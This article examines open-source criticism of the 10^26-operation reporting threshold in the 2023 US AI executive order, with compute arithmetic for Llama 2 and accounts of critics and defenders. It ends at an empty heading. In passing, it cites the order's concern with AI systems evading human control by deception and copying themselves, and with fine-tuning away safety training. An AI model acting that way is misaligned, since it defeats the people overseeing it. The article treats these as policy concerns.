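# Open-source criticism of the compute reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI

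## What did the order require, and what did it ask about open weights?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. A new order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Most of its nearly 20,000 words assigned work to the government itself. Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order's Achievements* counted around 150 separate requirements for more than 50 federal bodies.

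Only a few passages of the order bound private companies. Section 4.2 required developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government, and set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. Section 4.6 ordered a public study of powerful models that anyone can download. Developers, investors and researchers who favoured open models soon attacked the threshold. They called it arbitrary, doubted that the amount of computation indicated much about a model's danger, and feared that the rule would spread to smaller developers. Some advocates of openness, however, welcomed the order. Part of the dispute rested on a misreading of the order's text.

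### Weights, training and release

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's parameters, or weights. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". During training, the developer's software runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model.

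A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, on the kind of number computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while FLOP per second measures how fast a computer performs them. The order set thresholds of both kinds. It counted whole-number operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not get under a threshold by switching from one to the other.

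Meta trained Llama 2, a family of models from July 2023, in stages. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a first stage, pretraining, on 2 trillion tokens of text. Meta then turned the result into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, in this case example answers and human judgements of which answers were better. Much of the safety work took place during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining costs, and anyone who has the weights can do more of it, including to remove the safety training.

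Meta let the public download the weights of Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently (to have testers attack the model in search of faults). Llama 2 is called an open-weight model because its weights are public. Many people would also call it open source, but a developer can publish some parts of a model and keep others. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, later wrote a report for the President that describes a spectrum of openness, with weights, code, training data and documentation as separate parts that developers can release. Touvron and colleagues describe Llama 2's pretraining data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data".

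### What section 4.2 made companies report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting requirements on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The order used "dual-use foundation models" to mean general-purpose models that could pose serious risks.

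These companies had to tell the government about any current or planned training of such models and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and electronic security protected them. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had already done on four dangers: helping non-state actors develop or use biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence online or physical events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

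The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster (a group of machines wired together to work as one) to report its existence, location and computing power.

The order required developers who crossed the compute threshold to report, but nobody needed permission to proceed. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who read the whole order the day after it was signed, wrote in *On the Executive Order* that above the threshold you must report, "but can do what you want".

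The Secretary was to define which models and clusters these duties covered. Until then, interim lines applied:

- for any model, training compute of more than 10^26 operations (the reporting threshold);
- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as much;
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, with machines in a single datacenter and network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

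The Secretary of Commerce had wide power over these thresholds. After consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary was to define, and then "update as needed on a regular basis", the technical conditions for reporting. Section 4.2(b) did not limit how low the threshold could go or set a test that a new number had to meet. People who worried that the threshold would be lowered could therefore cite the order's text, whether or not such a change was likely.

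The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, and proposed a standing rule that September in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the main threshold of 10^26 for models and moved biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it kept the speed threshold of 10^20, raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the condition that the machines share one datacenter. It also specified that owners should calculate the speed "without sparsity". The original order had not mentioned sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and can double a chip's rated speed. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, calculated that the cluster threshold meant roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips without sparsity, or 25,000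 with it.

The order also left unclear whether a model above the compute threshold had to be reported if it was not a potential dual-use foundation model. Section 4.2(a) put the reporting duty on developers of potential dual-use foundation models, but the interim threshold in section 4.2(b) covered "any model" above it. Stanford HAI took the compute thresholds to apply to dual-use foundation models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2024 that this was its intention. Yet the Bureau's draft rule would have required companies to notify it of any training run above 10^26 operations and then answer detailed questions, so compute alone would have triggered the first notice. A general-purpose model below the threshold did not have to be reported under either reading, however many parameters it had.

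### How far away was 10^26?

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute from two figures, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule of six operations per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. To learn from the token, the software then works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. The regulation that Commerce proposed in 2024 also counted a multiplication with an addition as two operations.

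The rule is an approximation. Models of this kind also relate each token to the tokens before it, a step called attention, and part of that work grows with the length of the text rather than the number of parameters. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), leaves attention out on the grounds that it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the rule with a component-by-component count for the smallest Llama 2 model, and the detailed count is 12% higher. Errors of that size matter only for models very close to the threshold.

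No Llama 2 model sat anywhere near it. For the largest, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations,

which is about 1/120 of the reporting threshold. A rough check is possible from the other end. Touvron and colleagues report that pretraining this model took 1,720,320 hours of work by Nvidia A100 chips. If one spreads 8.4 × 10^23 operations over those hours, each chip performed about 136 trillion per second, or some 43% of the 312 trillion that Nvidia advertises as the chip's peak. That is a believable rate for a real training run, so the estimate is probably sound. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 238 trillion tokens of text in place of 2 trillion.

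Some people in the open-source world saw this immediately. Soumith Chintala, then an engineer at Meta, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that regulation would start at roughly 100 times the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The ratio was right, but the accompanying figure, about 5 × 10^24, does not fit the formula. If Chintala meant it as the compute for the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would be only twenty times higher.

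Closed models came closer to the threshold than open ones. OpenAI had not published the training compute of GPT-4, its best model at the time, but Stanford HAI cites an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 and calls it "just shy" of the threshold. The estimate is about a fifth of the threshold, which is close only on a logarithmic scale. Nearly a year after the order was signed, the Bureau of Industry and Security still judged that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

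The cluster threshold can't be compared directly with the reporting threshold, because it measures operations per second rather than total operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. This assumes that every chip works at its theoretical maximum throughout, which never happens. At 43% of that maximum, the figure just worked out for Llama 2, the same job would take about 27 days. Running at its maximum, the cluster could in principle have repeated all of GPT-3's training, which took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, in 52 minutes.

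The formula also shows how little computation fine-tuning adds. If a small company fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10 million tokens of its own documents, it would use 4.2 × 10^18 operations, one part in 200,000 of what Meta had used to train the model. The order did not settle whether a company that fine-tuned a model already above the reporting threshold would have to report it, since it covered any model "that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations without specifying by whom. The 2024 proposal was clearer, attaching the duty to whoever conducted a training run of that size. A company that fine-tuned someone else's giant model would have had to report only if its own run exceeded the threshold.

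### The study and its definition

Section 4.6 covered dual-use foundation models whose weights are "widely available", for instance because someone has posted them on the internet. Its opening sentence cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model".

Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, 270 days (until late July 2024) to consult industry, academia, civil society and others, and then send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The consultation was to cover the risks that arise when people fine-tune models with widely available weights or remove their safeguards, the benefits to innovation and research, including AI safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory or international ways of managing both. NTIA opened the consultation in February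 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. Section 4.6 put no duty on developers and contained no compute figure.

The scope of the study depended instead on section 3(k), which defined a dual-use foundation model. The model had to be "trained on broad data", contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". It would generally use self-supervision, or learning from raw text without human labels. It also had to be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber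 attacks through automated discovery of software flaws; and helping a system evade human control by deception. A model met the definition even if technical safeguards kept users away from the dangerous capabilities.

The order did not specify how many parameters counted as "tens of billions." Mowshowitz assumed 20 billion or more. NTIA excluded models with fewer than 10 billion from its study, and noted as a limitation that many highly capable open-weight models were that small. The open-weight models Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), its predecessor (65 billion) and Falcon (40 billion) already existed in October 2023 and met the size condition under either reading. Whether any of them could easily be made dangerous was contested, but the definition did not exclude them from the study in advance.

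The order's reporting threshold was based on training compute and was about 120 times the amount used for the largest Llama 2 model. The study's definition instead depended on the finished model's size and capacity for harm, and it covered models that people were already downloading. The two measures do not always rise together, as some later models show. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to a set of open models, including Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained on 36 trillion tokens. For Trinity Large, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the paper counts only the active ones. The table compares both models with the Llama 2 family.

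| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^26 | At least 10 billion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1/1,190 | No |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1/640 | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1/119 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1/58 | No |
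| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1/75 | Yes |

Qwen3-8B took twice the training compute of the largest Llama 2 and would still have been too small for NTIA's study. (The formula itself has aged well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses it for models that apply all their parameters to every token, with extra terms for reinforcement learning, where the model must also generate the text it learns from.)

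Many critics confused the two thresholds, which is understandable because the phrase "dual-use foundation model" appears in both the reporting duty and the study. A reader who looked up the definition found tens of billions of parameters, thought of Llama 2, and could easily conclude that Meta and similar developers would now have to file reports with the government. Some sympathetic readers made the same mistake. Mowshowitz quoted the compute threshold correctly and approved of it, but also described the reporting duty as covering models of "20B+ parameters plus dangerous plausible capabilities", and wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models developers would now build to stay under the limit. Developers would have had no reason to do this, because a 20-billion-parameter model would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

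Michael Borella made a different mistake in an early legal commentary on the patent-law site Patent Docs. Borella stated the interim thresholds accurately, but then treated the one for clusters, a speed of 10^20 operations per second, as the threshold for models. On that basis, Borella estimated that a developer would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers, at some $400,000 each, to reach it. That estimate was high even for a cluster. At the 32 petaflops per server that Borella cites, 3,125 servers, or 25,000 chips, would be enough, which agrees with Heim's lower figure. Borella added that because computing power gets cheaper every few years, the threshold might soon be "within reach of many entities".

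As a forecast about datacenters, this was reasonable. But someone who owned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second only had to report the cluster itself. A developer could use it to train models the size of Llama 2 all year without having to report any of them. A cluster a tenth as fast fell below the cluster threshold, but in 116 days at full speed it could still have trained a model above the model reporting threshold.

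## Who objected in the first weeks, and who did not?

Few of the order's early critics said much about the 10^26 threshold. In late October and November 2023, supporters of open AI models attacked lobbying by larger companies, the order's definitions, and the idea of regulating a technology instead of its uses. Some had read only the fact sheet that the White House released before the full text.

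### The quarrel over lobbying

The loudest accusation came on the weekend before the signing, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* reported. Regulatory capture happens when companies steer the rules that are supposed to restrain them. LeCun argued that the leading labs were frightening governments with talk of catastrophe, and that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division and taught at Stanford, made much the same argument to the Australian Financial Review, saying that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were spreading fear of human extinction. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, disagreed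 the following Tuesday, saying governments should address the dangers early rather than wait until they were imminent.

The public had not yet seen the text of the order, and neither LeCun nor Ng was discussing it. Both had a stake in the matter. LeCun's employer published the weights of Llama 2 and competed with the labs he accused. Ng ran AI Fund, which builds and finances start-ups, and listed it as his affiliation when he and LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* that week.

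There was some basis for the charge. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, had told Congress that he supported licensing of AI by an independent government body, according to the Press Herald, and a licensing scheme could well have kept small developers out. But the order created no licences, and its reporting threshold would have reached the accused companies first, since they were training the largest models. In his newsletter *AI #37*, ten days after the signing, Mowshowitz argued that Bruce Reed, whom Biden had put in charge of AI policy, was unlikely to be part of a plot to help the big technology companies because he had long opposed them. Rules can still help incumbents by accident, and Mowshowitz accepted that this happens a lot, even when officials set out to do the opposite.

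### The number, the applications, or any rule at all

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, criticized the threshold. Analytics India Magazine quotes a post in which Delangue compared limits on compute or model size to "counting the lines of code for software building". The length of a program doesn't show how much damage it can do. By this analogy, a count of operations measures the work that went into a model, not the result. The same objection applies to parameter counts, and so to the study's definition of a dual-use foundation model, although that definition also included a test of dangerous capability. Fortune (2025) describes Hugging Face as "a kind of marketplace of AI models", and the company needs developers to keep publishing them. Katie Link, also of Hugging Face, welcomed the order's tighter security for purchases of synthetic DNA but worried about its effect on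 biological research and open science.

Suhail Doshi, founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, called regulating FLOPs "the incorrect strategy" and offered at least $100,000 towards any lawsuit against an agency that tried to carry out the order.

Ng's response to the order was milder and more specific than the earlier attack on lobbying. Ng thought tying reporting to a compute threshold was a mistake, because more companies would cross it as computing got cheaper and because reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome. Ng also disliked the use of the Defense Production Act, which made AI look like a security problem. Ng conceded that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source" but objected to the direction it was taking. By mid-November, in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng was taking a broader message to two international meetings in San Francisco: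 governments should not outlaw open-source software or pass rules that stifle it.

Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI search company You.com, wanted the government to regulate applications rather than foundation models and research. So did LeCun and Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers use for training. This position matched the interests of LeCun's and Fan's employers. Socher's company sold an application, so the rules he preferred would have affected it more directly than the order's reporting duty did. But if Socher meant, as the magazine reported, that the order failed to address the risks of applications, such as those to privacy, he was wrong. The order had whole sections on civil rights, patients, students and privacy, and the reporting duty was one of the few parts aimed at models themselves.

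The same magazine article said that any model needing more than 10^23 integer operations had to be reported, and other people repeated this figure online in the first days. The figure came from a misreading of the lower threshold for biological models. The largest Llama 2 had taken more than 10^23 operations, so anyone who believed the figure applied to ordinary language models could easily have concluded that the order already covered Meta's open models.

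Some critics objected to AI regulation in general more than to the order's details. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote after the announcement that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had taken that view in September, before the order was issued, and recommended decentralised and open-source AI as the best protection. Neither company's business was training giant models, but both had a customer's interest in open ones. The Press Herald noted that companies were using open models to build their own tools without paying OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access. Garry Tan, head of Y Combinator, an incubator that makes its money from start-ups, objected on competition grounds and warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy".

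Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division and by then a board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected to nearly everything in the order. His essay *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published on Hardcore Software in the week of the signing, begins by criticizing the use of an executive order. Sinofsky argued that when Congress debates a law, it leaves a record of who argued for what, which an executive order lacks. He also considered an order a poor basis for planning a product because the next president can cancel it on the first day in office, as happened with this one.

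Sinofsky then argued that the order's definition of artificial intelligence would cover an ordinary financial spreadsheet that turns stock quotes into advice to buy or sell. The definition came from a 2020 law that funded AI research. A loose definition matters more in a regulation, where it can decide whether a product gets built, than in a spending law, where it wastes some money. Sinofsky made a similar complaint about the definition of dual-use foundation models, arguing that people could already do the dangerous things on the order's list with even inferior language models, or with the internet alone, so "everything that exists already fits within these definitions". Sinofsky also scorned the fixed numerical limits as an engineering mistake that would age badly.

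The spreadsheet example is a fair criticism of the drafting, and Mowshowitz agreed that the definition of AI needed fixing. But the reporting duty depended on compute, so a spreadsheet maker had nothing to report. The same limit applies to the complaint about existing models. Sinofsky nevertheless assumed the worst about how agencies would use broad language, writing that the order would constrain anything it could. His essay ends by recommending the section-by-section commentary by Mowshowitz, who found mostly requests for reports in the order.

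### The letter to President Biden

On 3 November 2023 Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, announced on X that he and a group of researchers, academics and founders had sent the President a letter about how the order could restrict open-source AI. He called open source "the only way to keep software safe and free from monopoly". *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), a commentary from a University of Minnesota law journal, dates the letter to the same day and describes the signatories as prominent academics, venture capital executives and heads of AI start-ups.

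The signatories included Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, as well as LeCun, Lütke and the economist Tyler Cowen. Others were Amjad Masad of Replit, which makes programming tools, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and the programmer John Carmack, whose own start-up was working towards human-level AI. They had close commercial links. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Replit, and a month later it led an investment round in Mistral. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, LeCun's employer. The signatures were therefore not independent of one another, though this does not make the arguments wrong, and people who build on open models would be expected to notice a threat to them first.

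One of the letter's two complaints was about the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The trade outlet Cointelegraph, in a story that Newsio republished, reported that the signatories called the definition "overly broad" and feared that smaller companies would be caught by requirements meant for larger ones. The report was accurate. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the letter critically in *AI #37*, described the complaint the same way, as did McNamara (2023), an engineer who said he had signed the letter, in *Open Source AI*. The posts that accompanied the letter, but not the letter itself, criticized the order's definition of AI in general, as Sinofsky also did.

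The best-known protest against the order targeted the definition in section 3(k), which refers to tens of billions of parameters and dangerous capabilities. The protest was wrong about who had to report in November 2023, since a start-up with a 70-billion-parameter model trained like Llama 2 did not have to. It was stronger on who might have to report later. Only the compute threshold exempted a small developer whose model fitted the definition, and the Secretary of Commerce had the power to change that threshold.

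The signatories' other complaint was about openness. They argued that American policy had long supported open-source software, that the order departed from this by making undue restrictions possible, and that cybersecurity would suffer if developers could not publish powerful models. They also warned that a requirement to show that models are safe would leave a few large companies in charge. The study was the only part of the order that singled out open-weight models, so this complaint was about what the study might lead to.

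It is less clear what the signatories wanted the President to do. The Minnesota commentary reports that they welcomed a discussion with the administration about rules that would leave room for open-source development, and McNamara describes a plea for continued engagement. Mowshowitz complained that they proposed no alternative definition or regime. The Soufan Center's *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a security briefing from mid-December, goes further and reports that they called for the reversal of parts of the order. According to the briefing, one especially contentious provision "requires AI developers to protect model weights" and so, in effect, stops them from publishing the weights. But section 4.2 required companies above the threshold to report what protection they gave their weights, without prescribing any.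 The November accounts, one by a supporter and the other by an opponent, fit a request for talks better than a demand for repeal.

Mowshowitz mainly challenged the signatories to say which part of the definition was too broad. He asked whether they wanted small companies to be free to lower the barrier to biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or build systems that evade human control, all without telling anyone what precautions they were taking. This challenge works against anyone who objects to the list of dangers, but it doesn't address the wording that made the definition broad. The definition included a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. A developer may not want to build a weapons tool and still publish a model that someone else can fine-tune into one. The order did not specify what counted as easy or how well the modified model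 had to perform, so it was unclear how many models the phrase covered. The signatories could have made this argument in detail, but by Mowshowitz's account they only asserted that the definition would cover models from small companies.

Advocates of AI safety rules often point out that models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can read off from the weights why a model gives the answer it does. The letter claimed, falsely, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The sentence appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of models, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false.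 Carmack, who had signed the letter, later called the claim "clearly incorrect", explained that he "hadn't proofread" it, and added that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado, another signatory, also acknowledged when pressed that it was untrue.

The error weakens the letter's argument that openness brings security, though it has no bearing on whether 10^26 was a sensible threshold or section 3(k) too broad. Outsiders find flaws in ordinary open-source software by reading the code. Nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a language model's weights in that way, so publishing them doesn't expose a flaw as publishing source code can. Outsiders can still test an open model, retrain it and experiment on its internals, which is a real advantage for research. But the signatories were claiming the full benefit of code review, which a model can offer only if it is not a black box.

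### Casado in the Senate, and the firm's later story

Casado made the claim again on 6 December 2023, in a statement for one of the AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer organised. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) does not mention the order or its threshold. It criticises "AI doomerism", by which Casado means predictions that AI will end humanity, and the ban on open-source AI or licensing system that might follow from them.

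Casado gave three reasons against prohibiting or inhibiting open source. The first was that inspection improves security, and here he repeated the black box claim. The second was that a few large corporations would gain control over a technology that shapes what people know, including their history. The third was that universities cannot afford to train large language models and would drop out of much of the research if nobody gave them any. He also argued that start-ups had helped give the United States its lead over China and that licensing would sideline them.

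The argument about universities doesn't depend on the black box claim. Academics who study how models work need the weights, and few have the money to produce their own. This is a good argument against a ban. It applies to the reporting duty only if a company such as Meta would stop releasing models because it had to file reports on them, and Casado did not argue in the statement that this would happen.

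Others at the firm criticized the order more directly. Co-founder Ben Horowitz told Axios that parts of it, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024). That spring, two of the firm's members wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the true purpose of AI regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups. They also disclosed the firm's stake in the question, writing that it had met thousands of start-ups that were building software on open language models.

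The firm came to treat the order as a turning point. In the week after the signing, Casado told a reporter that most AI engineers and entrepreneurs had watched the regulatory debate from a distance, and that the order had shown them regulation could arrive sooner than they expected. Nearly two years later, in *The State of American AI Policy*, a recording for the firm, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) described how American policy had moved "from 'pause AI' to 'build'". Their account starts with executive orders that "chilled innovation" and caught technologists off guard, and ends with the AI Action Plan of 2025, which favoured open source. It is quite believable that the order startled them into politics, but they had lobbied for the outcome they were describing, so the recording is better evidence of the order's effect on the firm than of its effect on innovation.

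### Friends of openness who saw good news

On 31 October, the day after the signing, three academics with a record of defending open models reached nearly the opposite verdict. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford judged that the order seemed "on balance" to be good news. None of them was selling a model, though they had urged policymakers to adopt some of the measures they now praised.

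They sorted the kinds of policy that might affect openness into six groups and looked for each in the order. They cared most about licensing and liability. Under licensing, only approved organisations may build or release advanced models. Strict liability for what users do with a model can amount to a ban on publishing weights, because developers cannot control a model once people have downloaded it. The order contained neither, but it did contain the reporting duty, which they said was not a "deal breaker" for open models because every open model to date had been trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

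The three authors welcomed other provisions without reservation. The order told agencies to promote competition in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the largest companies had written it. It started a pilot of a national research resource to give academics some of the computing power that companies have. It also sought to protect the targets of misuse, for example through better screening of people who order synthetic DNA. The authors preferred this to keeping capable models away from bad actors, which they thought would fail. Such defences help whether an attacker's model is open or closed, so they make the question of who may publish models somewhat less urgent.

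Narayanan and colleagues doubted that compute, or any criterion fixed in advance, could predict how risky a particular model would be. They warned that a register of models might lead to the licensing they opposed, and that if reporting proved burdensome, developers might cluster just below the threshold and leave the largest models to a few companies. They shared several premises with Delangue and Ng but, unlike them, weighed the threshold against the rest of the order and against the harsher measures that had been under discussion in Washington that autumn.

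Narayanan and colleagues objected that the order required no transparency about training data, the people who label that data, or how the public was using models. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technical publisher O'Reilly Media and an early promoter of open source, had a related complaint that the reporting rule covered no existing model. This had reassured Narayanan and colleagues about open developers, but O'Reilly wanted the order to require more, and sooner, because the rule also let every closed model on the market go unreported.

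The White House had not taken a side. Arati Prabhakar, who directed its Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Platformer on the day of the signing that open source had been a powerful engine of innovation and business, and that its ability to spread the technology was "phenomenal". She had worked in both venture capital and the Defense Department, and said that people would call this spread democratising in the first job and proliferating in the second.

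### Too early, or early on purpose?

Mowshowitz was impatient with the angrier reactions because he thought people were denouncing approval rules, bans and tests that the order did not contain. In his view, its main demand on companies was that a very few of them tell the government what they were doing. Some of the press added to the confusion. The Press Herald reported that the order laid out a plan for "testing and approval guidelines", and Platformer said that companies above the threshold had to perform safety tests. On Mowshowitz's reading, companies only had to report whatever tests they had run, and a company that had run none could comply by sending an email saying so.

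In *AI #37*, Mowshowitz called it reasonable to fear that regulation will strangle AI, as he believes it has strangled much else, and to worry that officials were acting before they understood the technology. But the belief that warnings about AI are a business plan of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had never made much sense to him.

When accused of fighting imaginary rules, the critics reasonably replied that rules grow and should be resisted before they do. Nabeel Qureshi, a writer and technologist, said regulations usually start out reasonable but worried that they only ever tighten, and he cited the boards that review research on human subjects. Brian Chau, another opponent of AI regulation, thought limits based on FLOPs "basically fine" but objected to what the administration might later do with a register of models and datacenters. Even a mild order also put terms such as "model weights"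 and compute thresholds into federal policy, and having those terms already defined would make a second rule easier to write.

Mowshowitz could not dismiss this, because he also expected the rules to grow, and hoped they would. He believes that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. *AI #37* predicts that the reporting of tests "could and likely will evolve into some form of testing requirement", and that open models will at some point become too dangerous to release. He and the people he was mocking largely agreed about where the rules were heading, but disagreed about whether AI posed a catastrophic risk that would justify stricter ones. Someone who expects no catastrophe has good reason to resist even a small first step towards controls.

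The ratchet argument is weak because it applies to every first step. It would have applied equally to a threshold a thousand times higher, or to a rule that required one page a year. Mowshowitz objected that a person who responds the same way to every proposal conveys no information about any of them. For the argument to be useful, critics have to identify what makes a particular rule likely to grow. In this order, they could have cited the Secretary's open-ended power to update the technical conditions for reporting. A request to limit that power would have been concrete and would have suited the start-ups that the letter was meant to protect, but Mowshowitz's account of the letter mentions no such request.

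## Where did the figure of 10^26 come from, and was it arbitrary?

Critics who called the threshold arbitrary could have meant either that nobody had a good reason to choose 10^26 over, say, 10^25, or that training compute is the wrong thing to measure, which would make any number equally bad. Delangue's remark about counting lines of code was the second kind of complaint. Some critics did not separate the two. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of rules that focus on models, calls 10^26 "an arbitrary FLOPs threshold" under a heading about a misplaced focus on FLOPs. But a regulator can choose a number carefully or carelessly whether or not compute is a good measure, so the choice of 10^26 deserves its own examination.

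### The number before the order

The figure appeared in Senate testimony nearly six weeks before Biden signed the order. On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, recommended to a subcommittee that Congress make developers of powerful AI protect their models from theft and leaks (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). He suggested that the duty could start with models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and his only justification for the figure was the phrase "several times larger than any AI system made before".

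Alstott proposed an independent assessment of the same models, like the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and thought the government could hold back a model that failed. The order later used the same number but required only reports from developers.

The number also appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper whose co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An appendix on legal definitions discusses treating any broadly trained model above some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. The advantages it lists are that such a rule is simple and objective, that developers can apply it before training starts, and that anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. However, *Frontier AI Regulation* makes no definite recommendation. The paper first came out in July 2023, but its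 current version dates from a week after the order was signed, so Alstott's testimony is firmer evidence that the number predates the order.

The appendix also suggests an initial blanket exemption for models trained with less than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", so that small companies and academics would know they did not have to do anything. A footnote estimates that a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. The Llama 2 figures support this. At the rate Meta's chips achieved, 10^26 operations would take about 205 million chip-hours, or $205 million at a dollar an hour. Newer chips would lower the cost.

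Another suggestion in the same appendix would have alarmed supporters of open models. A developer could publish a model trained with less compute than the threshold, and someone else could then train it past the threshold. As a possible remedy, the paper suggested minimal requirements for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. The order included no such requirements. With a threshold of 10^26, they would have begun somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, not far above the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

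How the number got from these proposals into the order is only partly known. According to a 2024 Senate Commerce Committee letter from Senator Ted Cruz to RAND, Politico had reported that Alstott and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the threshold. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND is therefore the most likely route, but no public document shows who added the figure to the draft. The Biden administration gave no reason for the figure in the order, and no official appears to have publicly explained it since.

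### Just above GPT-4

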